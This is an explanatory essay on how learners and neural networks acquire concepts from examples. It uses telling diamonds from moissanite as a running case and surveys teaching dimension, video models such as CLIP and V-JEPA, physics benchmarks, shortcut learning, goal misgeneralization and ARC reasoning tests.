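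This can make teaching very laborious. Suppose a tray holds 100 stones, and the learner believes that either all of them are diamonds or all but one are. If stone 42 is the exception, the teacher needs to show only that stone. But if all of them are diamonds, she has to show every stone, because any stone she left out could be the exception. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to prove that the teaching dimension can be as large as the number of concepts minus one. They also prove that removing the one hard concept from such a class (here, "all the stones are diamonds") reduces the dimension to one.

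Large neural networks can memorise individual exceptions, so they could represent many concepts that match the intended one except in a few cases. No realistic number of examples would rule out all of these concepts. If a network generalises well from a modest training set, its design and training must make them unlikely, as a prior does for a Bayesian learner.

### The rough diamond and the moissanite

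A concept is much easier to teach when the learner considers only simple combinations of features. Suppose a concept requires $r$ particular features out of $n$, where $r < n$. The teacher first shows an object with only those $r$ features and says that it counts. This excludes every concept that requires any other feature. Then, for each required feature, she shows an object that lacks only that feature and says that it doesn't count. This takes $r + 1$ examples in total. No shorter list will do, because she needs at least one object that counts, and each object that doesn't count can prove the need for only one feature.

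Suppose the target is "has the diamond lattice" and the learner considers four features: having the diamond lattice, being clear, being polished and sparkling. With $r = 1$, the teacher needs only two examples. The first is a dull, rough diamond labelled "diamond". It has the lattice but none of the other features, so none of those can be necessary. The second is a polished moissanite (silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as an alternative to diamond) labelled "not diamond". It is clear and sparkles but lacks the lattice, so the lattice must be necessary.

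This count assumes that a concept can require features to be present but never to be absent. If the learner also considers "has the lattice and is not polished", the two examples fit that concept too, and the teacher needs a third example, a polished, sparkling diamond.

A bigger difficulty is that the learner may not be able to tell which features the examples have. In an ordinary video of two rings, a moissanite and a diamond can look the same. Suppose the learner can detect clarity, polish and sparkle, but not the crystal lattice. The two stones then have the same detectable features but opposite labels. No rule based on those three features fits both labels, so the learner must either look for a hidden difference or treat one of the labels as a mistake.

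The teacher can address this by showing a physical test in the video. A camera can easily record that a loose diamond sinks in methylene iodide, a heavy liquid gemmologists use, while a loose moissanite, which is less dense, floats. A common jeweller's tester, which measures how well a stone conducts heat, would be a poor choice because moissanite conducts heat well enough to pass as diamond on many of them. The liquid test doesn't distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia, which is denser than diamond and also sinks. If every diamond in the training videos sinks and every other stone floats, the concept "sinks in this liquid" also fits the examples.

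Alternatively, someone the learner has reason to trust can say which stone is which. The learner can then infer that the stones differ, but not how. A system that knows about silicon carbide and its crystals from chemistry texts could work out the difference. A system that has only seen videos of jewellery might well conclude that the labels were wrong.

### Learning from a helpful teacher

In Goldman and Kearns's model, the learner uses the examples' labels but infers nothing from the teacher's choice of examples, whereas people do. Lewis and Frank cite experiments, including earlier work of their own, which suggest that three similar examples narrow people's choices only when a knowledgeable teacher picked them. Spencer and colleagues report that in Xu and Tenenbaum's work, which Lewis and Frank also cite, learners who picked the extra examples themselves generalised more broadly. This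 makes sense, because a learner who picks out two more Dalmatians learns that they are feps but learns nothing about why a teacher might have passed over the poodles.

The study of teaching sequences and their relatives grew into a field called machine teaching, and *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) cites a 2014 paper by Patrick Shafto and colleagues as its application to pedagogy. Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths proposed that teachers and learners reason about each other. In its simplest form the model has two parts:

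$$p_{\text{teacher}}(X \mid h) \propto p_{\text{learner}}(h \mid X), \qquad p_{\text{learner}}(h \mid X) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(X \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner interprets the examples assuming she chose them that way. Each side's behaviour depends on the other's, so one solves the model by starting with a naive learner, working out which examples the teacher would choose, then working out how a learner who expects those choices would interpret them, and repeating.

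We can apply one round of this reasoning to the four hypotheses from the invented case. A teacher who means "diamonds" knows that three shop diamonds will leave a naive learner only 44 per cent sure of her meaning, but that including even one diamond from outside a shop will make it about 95 per cent sure. If the learner sees three shop diamonds, it should therefore suspect that she meant "shop diamonds", and its probability for "diamonds" falls from 44 to about 27 per cent.

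A learner that assumes its examples were chosen to teach can learn more from well-chosen examples than the size principle allows, but carelessly chosen ones will also mislead it more. Much of the material that developers train on was not chosen to teach anything. People who post pictures of engagement rings don't choose them to show whether the concept covers all diamonds or only those sold in shops, and a system that assumed they did would mistake habits of photography for deliberate clues about the concept.

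Demonstrations of an activity raise the same issue. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues compared people carrying out a task with people trying to teach it by carrying it out. The teachers changed their behaviour in ways that made the goal easier to infer. Standard algorithms that infer a demonstrator's goal from her actions also learned more from the teachers.

A video might show a worker sorting diamonds from other stones at a mine. If she is only doing her job, she may pass over a lump of quartz without a glance, and a viewer can't tell whether she rejected it or failed to see it. If she is trying to teach, she can pick up the quartz, test it and drop it in the reject tray. That demonstration could be as useful as many hours of ordinary footage, because it supplies the contrasting example that a small set of teaching examples needs.

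### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People have also learned ideas from a machine through selected examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing only against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

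They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", which means that it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. To test for this, they check whether they can transfer the concept to another player and improve its results. They assume that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, which are the numbers its network computes when it looks at a position. For each concept $c$ and network layer $l$, they search for a vector $v_{c,l}$:

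$$\min \|v_{c,l}\|_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

The constraints require the vector to capture something about a position, or about the reasons behind a planned sequence of moves. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries, $\|v_{c,l}\|_1$, tends to set most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The search for the vector uses both the network and AlphaZero's calculation of future moves, because AlphaZero uses both to choose a move.

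Most directions found this way would be useless for a lesson, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if another AI system that lacked it could learn it and do better on a related task. The concept also had to contain information that was present in the activations from AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, each pairing a position that illustrates the concept with AlphaZero's continuation.

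In one puzzle, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The four grandmasters had to learn the concept from positions like this one, without a definition in words. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind those moves.

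This is encouraging for teaching by example, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters learned chess in very different ways. But the grandmasters were exceptionally well prepared. The researchers chose them partly because the new ideas might lie just beyond what such players could discover alone. The ideas also tended to combine familiar chess concepts in unfamiliar ways, so the grandmasters already knew most of the concepts involved. A beginner would probably have learned very little from the same positions.

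Schut and colleagues tested only four players and compared each with his or her own earlier results, so practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. Their method can also miss any concept that AlphaZero doesn't represent as a single direction.

A grandmaster could also find AlphaZero's move without having learned its concept. He might retreat the queen because he has noticed that AlphaZero often plays quiet moves in these puzzles, and this would improve his score. To test whether he had learned the plan, the researchers would need positions where the quiet move is wrong and the plan requires a different one. These positions would serve the same purpose as the polished moissanite.

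## What networks learn from watching video

Most networks that learn from images and video use self-supervised learning on huge collections of recordings that no teacher chose. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Training therefore encourages the network to represent a property of the world only if doing so improves its answers.

This matters for diamonds because an ordinary video never shows a stone's crystal lattice, and it shows hardness only if someone scratches something with the stone. Whether training encourages a network to represent such properties depends on what the network has to predict. It may have to predict which caption belongs to a picture, or it may have to predict a hidden region of a clip, either as an abstract description or pixel by pixel.

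### Matching pictures to words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned by matching 400 million images from the web to the text that accompanied them. The method uses two networks. An image encoder turns picture $i$ into a list of numbers, the vector $v_i$, and a text encoder turns the accompanying text into a vector $u_i$ of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs at a time. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss for the pictures:

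$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i^{\top} u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i^{\top} u_j/\tau)}$$

The product $v_i^{\top}u_j$ measures how well picture $i$ matches text $j$, and $\tau$ is a small constant that exaggerates the differences between these products. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right text for picture $i$, out of all $N$ texts in the batch. A similar loss uses the probability of the right picture for each text, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

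The network can lower this loss by representing anything visible that helps it tell the pictures apart. If only one picture in the batch shows jewellery, the network can match it to the caption "diamond ring" without representing anything specific to diamonds. Suppose instead that the batch contains just two pictures, of a diamond ring and a moissanite ring that look the same, each with a correct caption. Because the pixels are almost the same, the image encoder produces almost the same vector for both. The network's lowest loss is then about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which it reaches by giving each caption a probability of one half. It can improve on that only by memorising some accidental detail of the photographs.

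So this method encourages a network to represent composition only where composition affects how things look, or where something else in the picture reveals it. Captions that mention hardness make little difference, because the network learns from them what things people call hard tend to look like.

### Word meanings from one child's recordings

Quine's linguist had to work out what "gavagai" meant from what was in view when people said it. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a neural network much the same problem in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances addressed to the child and trained the network to match them.

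The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On frames from the child's own videos, covering 22 concepts such as "car", "crib" and "sand", it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned from words and objects occurring together, without any built-in rules about what words can mean.

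CLIP scored only slightly higher on the same frames, at 66.7 per cent. A second test used photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, which looked very different from the child's home. CLIP got 99.4 per cent right and the child's network 34.7 per cent. Testing only on the home videos would have made the two networks seem about equally good.

The network also did worse on words such as "hand" and "toy", whose examples vary a lot in appearance. "Diamond" would be a word of this kind if the training examples covered every kind of diamond. The network could handle some variation, though. It learned that "stairs" covers both indoor and outdoor stairs, which it represented as two separate clusters.

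Later work has mostly confirmed the result but not improved on it much. Vong and Lake trained separate networks on recordings of three children and tested each on 41 categories. The networks scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The child whose network scored lowest often heard the parents discussing things that weren't in view. For the original child, training on about three and a half times as much data raised the score on the 22 concepts to only 63.2 per cent.

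In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to measure how often speech matches the scene in 325 hours of recordings from 19 children's families. They found a close match for only about 12.6 per cent of adult utterances, and some of these matches were false. For example, "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen with no fork in view.

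Two projects changed the method to deal with such conditions. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that first picks out candidate objects and tracks them through the seconds around an utterance. This raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the original network on a 15-category version of the test. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can learn many of the words from a single pass through the recordings in their original order, whereas earlier networks cycled through shuffled data hundreds of times.

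These studies are good evidence that a simple method can connect words to things people recognise by sight. Even for sand, which is a material, appearance was enough. None of the tests included two things that look the same but have different names.

### Predicting a description of what is hidden

V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, learns without any words. Training hides blocks of a video, and an encoder $f_\theta$ turns the visible part $V_C$ into an abstract description. A second network, the predictor $p_\phi$, uses this to guess the description of the hidden part $\bar V_C$. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$, supplies the right answer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the loss:

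$$\big\|\,p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_C)\big) - f_{\bar\theta}(\bar V_C)\,\big\|_1$$

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted description and the actual one. After each step, the copy moves slightly toward the current encoder, so the description the network has to predict changes as it learns.

Because the network predicts descriptions rather than pixels, it can leave out details it could not have predicted. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies the method to videos of surgery, gives smoke and bright reflections as examples. The flashes from a cut diamond depend on tiny movements of the stone, so training does little to make the network record each flash, though the network may still record that the object sparkles.

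An encoder that described every clip the same way would have zero loss but be useless. The slowly changing copy helps prevent this in practice, but a low loss still doesn't prove that the descriptions are useful. *OmniRAS* makes this point to explain why researchers need separate tests of what the network represents.

This kind of training can reward a network for representing an invisible property if that property affects what happens later in the clip. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) examines three such properties: the elasticity of a bouncing object, the viscosity of a liquid and the friction under a sliding object. A still photograph doesn't show a ball's elasticity, but the first bounce does, which helps the network predict the second.

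A network can learn about hardness the same way if a clip shows one thing scratching another. But diamond and moissanite both scratch glass, so clips of them doing so don't teach the network to distinguish them. It would need clips of a diamond scratching moissanite, which people seldom film.

### Testing for intuitive physics

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed the model pairs of videos that were identical except that one broke a physical rule. In one impossible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out. The model predicted each stretch of video from the frames before it, and the researchers measured its "surprise" by its prediction error. The model passed if the error was larger for the impossible video.

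V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys test, and 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A model that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text did little better than untrained networks. A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of video scored above 70 per cent on every property that IntPhys tests.

The successes were mainly on whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. A smaller version of V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The researchers suggest that these interactions may be rare in the training videos, or that a system may need to handle objects to learn about them. If so, hardness would also be difficult to learn from video, because it shows only when objects interact.

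Several of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another, which means the motion alone isn't enough to tell which videos are possible. For example, a ball can roll straight down a path if the path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way.

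| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in text) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The models' scores on IntPhys 2 overstate their typical performance, because each is the best of several runs. V-JEPA's near-perfect result on the older test clearly did not reflect a general grasp of objects. But Garrido and colleagues note that these models process only three or four seconds of video at a time, while the new videos last about ten, so limited memory may explain some of the failures. The table also casts some doubt on the idea that prediction in an abstract space is the key. Cosmos did well on the older test, and it predicts in the space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them.

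V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). With fewer than 62 hours of additional robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and put down objects in places it had not seen. Since the model did so poorly on IntPhys 2, this suggests that a robot can handle objects usefully with a patchy knowledge of physics.

The robot plans by looking for actions that lead to a scene whose description matches the target's. Its planning therefore depends on what the descriptions capture, as *V-JEPA 2* (2025) acknowledges. If the target is a picture of a diamond in a box, and the encoder describes diamond and moissanite in the same way, a moissanite in the box will match the target just as well.

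### What the surprise scores measure

A large prediction error may have little to do with the broken rule. Researchers usually average the error over the whole picture and many frames, so a difference elsewhere in the scene can affect it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses this by marking where and when the violation becomes visible and measuring the error only there.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on a large V-JEPA 2 model distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58 per cent of the time, and answered a four-choice question about the scene's appearance correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Appearance was much easier to read out, but the two tasks aren't comparable in difficulty, so the figures don't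 show how much more the network represents about appearance than about physics. The 58 per cent was still higher than the score of a classifier that used only simple facts about colour and motion, so the network does contain some information about the physical events.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether a model would learn physics better from a child's view of the world than from internet video. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from children's head cameras, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. They concluded that more or different video may not be enough, and that a model may also need data about actions. That could well be right, but this experiment supports it only weakly. All four models they compared scored between 50 and 54 per cent, including one trained on over a million hours of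 video. Because all the scores were near chance, we can't tell from them whether one kind of video is better than another.

### Generating the missing pixels

Other models predict the frames themselves. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained one to predict a frame $f_2$ from an earlier frame $f_1$ and a random 10 per cent of the patches of $f_2$. If $\hat f_2$ is the prediction, training minimises the average of

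$$\|f_2 - \hat f_2\|^2$$

over all pairs of frames. The model can get the objects' appearance from $f_1$, and it has to infer from the few visible patches how everything has moved.

This loss counts every pixel, even those that can't be predicted. Suppose a pixel will be white (1) or black (0) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, a grey that never occurs, so such models produce blurred pictures when the future is uncertain. Many commercial video generators avoid the blur by learning to sample one of the possible futures.

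Pixel prediction can also reward a model for representing hardness, but usually by very little. In these 256-by-256-pixel frames, a scratch that covers 30 pixels takes up less than 0.05 per cent of the image. A model that predicts everything except the scratch therefore already has a very low error, and learning which stone is harder can reduce it only slightly.

Even so, the model from Aw and colleagues learned a lot about objects from 868 hours of video recorded by 34 children's head cameras. To find an object's outline, the researchers shifted one small patch of it in the input and looked at which other pixels the model predicted would move too. This method required no labels and worked about as well as some systems trained on labelled outlines. On a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, the model scored close to 100 per cent in most categories. V-JEPA 2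 did equally well after its usual training, but not after training on the children's videos.

So a model that predicts pixels can learn some physics from a child's view of the world, and the failure Su and colleagues found doesn't apply to every training method. But the new test is much easier. It covers less than half a second, shows the model where the hand ends up, and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is. It also leaves out hidden objects and differences in mass. Aw and colleagues say their model does not address how named categories arise.

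### Laws or similar cases

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained generators on simple simulated videos of shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell, so they knew the exact laws involved. The generators were very accurate on new videos with speeds and sizes like those in training. They failed outside that range, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this.

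The errors suggested that the generators were copying the most similar training videos. In one experiment, all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue. When the researchers started a video with a blue ball, the generator turned it into a blue square. By varying which features conflicted, they found that colour most influenced which examples the generator copied, followed by size, speed and then shape.

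These models were trained from scratch on very simple videos, so the order may be different in a large commercial generator. Still, a model that continues a video mainly by resemblance would be a poor source of knowledge about moissanite, because it would show the stone behaving like the diamonds it resembles.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test that uses films of real events. A video generator continues each film from its opening, and the researchers compare the result with what actually happened. The generators available at the time did badly, and those that made the most realistic videos weren't the most accurate about physics. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are out of date, but a realistic video can still get the physics wrong.

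Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a video generator has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generator shows an apple falling, it may have modelled the scene, or it may just be following a prompt that mentions a falling apple. A prompt such as "a diamond scratches a sapphire" raises the same problem, because it already states the result.

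### From good prediction to the concept

A good video predictor might have the concept of diamond because the world's hidden properties cause what we see. A model that predicted every possible video perfectly would have to keep track of these properties somehow. But real training covers only some videos, and we can work out how much tracking a hidden property would improve the model's predictions on them.

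Let $P$ be the visible part of a clip, $F$ the hidden part and $Z$ the composition of the stone in it. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to what it can't see, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Knowing the composition would then lower the best possible average loss by

$$H(F \mid P) - H(F \mid P, Z) = I(F; Z \mid P)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty and $I$ is the information that $Z$ adds about $F$ once the model has seen $P$. If diamonds and moissanites do the same things in every training clip, this is zero. If one clip in a thousand shows a test whose result depends on which of two equally likely materials the stone is made of, knowing the material saves one bit in that clip and 0.001 bits on average. V-JEPA uses a different loss, but there too a property with no effect on the hidden part can't improve the prediction.

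The visible part must also contain some clue to the composition, because no one tells the model what $Z$ is. Suppose a video shows someone dropping a clear stone into methylene iodide, the heavy liquid that separates diamond from moissanite, then taking it out and dropping it in again. If the stone sank the first time, a good model will predict that it sinks again. The model therefore benefits from storing something invisible about the stone, but it only needs to store that the stone sinks in this liquid, which is also true of cubic zirconia.

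So predicting ordinary videos well is weak evidence that a model has the concept of diamond. The evidence would be stronger if the videos included lookalikes and a range of physical tests whose results no simpler property could explain, and if the model also did well on stones and tests it had not seen.

A failed test can also be misleading, because the network may contain information that the test doesn't bring out. When Aw and colleagues tested their model by comparing its internal features, a common method with other models, it performed about as well as other self-supervised models. When they shifted patches and observed the effects, the same model performed comparably to specialised systems.

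### What text adds to video

Text contains facts that no camera records, such as that moissanite is silicon carbide. A network trained only on text can learn these facts but can't recognise a stone in a photograph. A network trained on both text and images can go from how something looks to its name, and from its name to its properties.

*Accelerating Physical Property Reasoning for Augmented Visual Cognition* (2025) describes a system that works this way. The system gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, two to four views of an object. The model names the likely materials and supplies values for properties such as density, hardness and elasticity. It doesn't need to measure the object because it can draw on what people have written about each material.

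The weak point is the step where the model names the material. If the photographs show a moissanite and the model calls it diamond, it will give a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre instead of about 3.2, and the wrong hardness and composition. A test that uses only everyday objects will rarely catch this kind of mistake, because the material of an everyday object, such as a glass vase, is usually clear from its appearance.

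People can also learn from text which visible details matter. Moissanite, which is silicon carbide, splits light into two rays, so its facet edges can look double under a magnifier, while diamond's look single. A network trained only on videos might learn to detect the doubling, but nothing in the videos would connect it with silicon carbide. Someone who has read about moissanite knows to look for the doubling and what it indicates. They may also know that cubic zirconia doesn't show it, so single edges don't prove that a stone is diamond.

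An expert or a trusted teacher can correctly name an individual stone. If a video of a ring comes with a laboratory report, a system that has read about the material can also check the report against other evidence, such as the stone's weight and size.

A system also needs to recognise when it can't tell what an object is made of. *Analytic Dynamics* (2026) uses the newer GPT-5.5 to estimate how objects will deform, and instructs it to choose the most likely material if the visual evidence is ambiguous. That is sensible for a simulation that needs some value to run, but someone buying a diamond would want the system to say that the picture isn't enough to identify the stone and ask for a test.

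## Learning a rule that fits the examples but is not the intended one

Suppose a developer films a thousand diamonds in jewellers' shops and a thousand other objects elsewhere, then trains a network to recognise the clips that show a diamond. The rule "there is a diamond here" classifies every clip correctly, but so does "this is a jeweller's shop". The shop rule is a proxy concept, which agrees with the intended concept on the training examples but differs from it in other cases. The developer can't detect that a network has learned the shop rule from its training error, or by testing it on more clips from the same places, because the rule gives the right answers there too.

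### Why the easier rule wins

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so features that reduce the loss quickly gain influence first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

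A small example shows why availability matters. Let $z_c$ be 1 if a clip shows a diamond and −1 if it doesn't, and let $z_s$ be 1 if the clip shows a shop and −1 if it doesn't. The network receives these features with strengths $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_s$. The shop fills most of the frame and the stone only a little of it, so $\alpha_s$ is larger. The network computes a score and answers "diamond" if the score is positive:

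$$f = w_c\,\alpha_c z_c + w_s\,\alpha_s z_s$$

Both weights start at zero. In the training clips, $z_c$ and $z_s$ always equal the correct label (1 for "diamond", −1 otherwise). With the standard loss for this kind of task, gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = \alpha_c\, g(t), \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = \alpha_s\, g(t)$$

The factor $g(t)$ is the same for both, and it shrinks toward zero as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers. So each weight stays proportional to its feature's strength, and each feature's contribution to the score is proportional to the square of that strength. If the shop is four times as strong as the stone, it contributes sixteen times as much. For a diamond in a field, the stone adds 1 unit to the score and the absence of a shop subtracts 16, so the network outputs "not diamond".

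Real data usually contain some exceptions, such as a diamond outside a shop. Hermann and colleagues tested whether such exceptions are enough to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. They generated artificial data in which the intended feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, while a shortcut feature predicted it less often but was easier to extract from the input. Linear models, like the one above, weighted the two features in a way that was fairly close to the statistical optimum. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks relied on it even more. When the shortcut was easy enough to extract, the networks relied on it more than on the intended feature.

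In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A standard image classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better guide. A classifier learning to recognise diamonds could similarly rely on the jeweller's counter, because it takes up more of the picture than the stone.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues were among those who found in 2018 that image classifiers recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. Geirhos's 2020 review called this kind of failure shortcut learning. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest. A classifier can learn to look for the drain,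 and will then do worse on patients who still need one.

Checking what a network learns early in training can miss shortcuts that it learns later. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network trained on bird photographs with two shortcuts learned one before the correct distinction and the other after it.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed how learning a proxy affects an agent's behaviour. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

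The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The reward had been correct throughout, and the training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

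"Reach the end" is ambiguous, since the agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall. The trained system had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had apparently learned different proxies, going right for the actor and being near the wall for the critic. The coin may still have had a slight influence on the agent, which missed it a little less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

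Agents were much less likely to skip the coin in the test when 2 per cent of the training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and larger shares helped further. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level could then find them anywhere.

The 2 per cent figure is not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents later ran to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

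If the videos show diamonds only in shops, the equivalent of moving the coin is to film some diamonds in drawers, museums and mines, and some other stones on jewellers' counters. This is easy once someone has thought of it. Langosco and colleagues knew what to vary because they built their experiment around the confusion between the coin and the end of the level. But a developer who hasn't noticed that all the diamonds in the videos are polished has no particular reason to film a rough one.

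In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, because nothing in training had established whether the goal was "yellow" or "line". Colour also outweighed shape in the simple video generators that Kang and colleagues trained.

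All these agents had no training outside the game. A model that has already learned about diamonds from text may behave differently, because later training can attach a label to a concept the model already has.

### Correct answers and unintended rules

Some tests directly measure whether a system can find a rule from a few examples. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Its successor, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), uses only tasks that people find easy and that no one can memorise in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. Leading models have since scored much higher.

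The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent. One common failure was finishing a level without learning how the game worked, so the success didn't help the model afterwards. A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that on 96 per cent of levels, a newer OpenAI model used fewer actions than the median person tested. This model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. Current systems are evidently much better at finding rules that work, but a rule can work on a test without being the one the designers intended.

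The original ARC benchmark showed how a system can learn a rule that fits the examples but is not the intended one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most of the benchmark's tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and that some systems could exploit statistical regularities or find answers by brute-force search.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, which has 480 simple grid puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". The models received each grid as a table of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and were asked for both the rule and the answer. The researchers judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

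| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. That rule treats arbitrary colour codes as quantities, but it fitted all the examples and produced the correct answer.

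The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. People saw pictures, which gave them little reason to sort colours by number, and for about 19 per cent of their correct answers the rule was missing or impossible to classify. A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer, although the rule matched the answer in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half the cases.

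Beger and colleagues also tested the later GPT-5.2 on ARC tasks in which they replaced the digits that encode colours with symbols such as "!" and "?". On the original ARC, its scores in two runs fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67. On ARC-AGI-2 they fell from about 23 per cent to 17 and 13. The researchers suspect that the model had become too used to the digits. A solver that had fully grasped a grid's rule shouldn't lose this much when the colour codes change, though the symbols may also just be harder to process. These models are no longer the strongest, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

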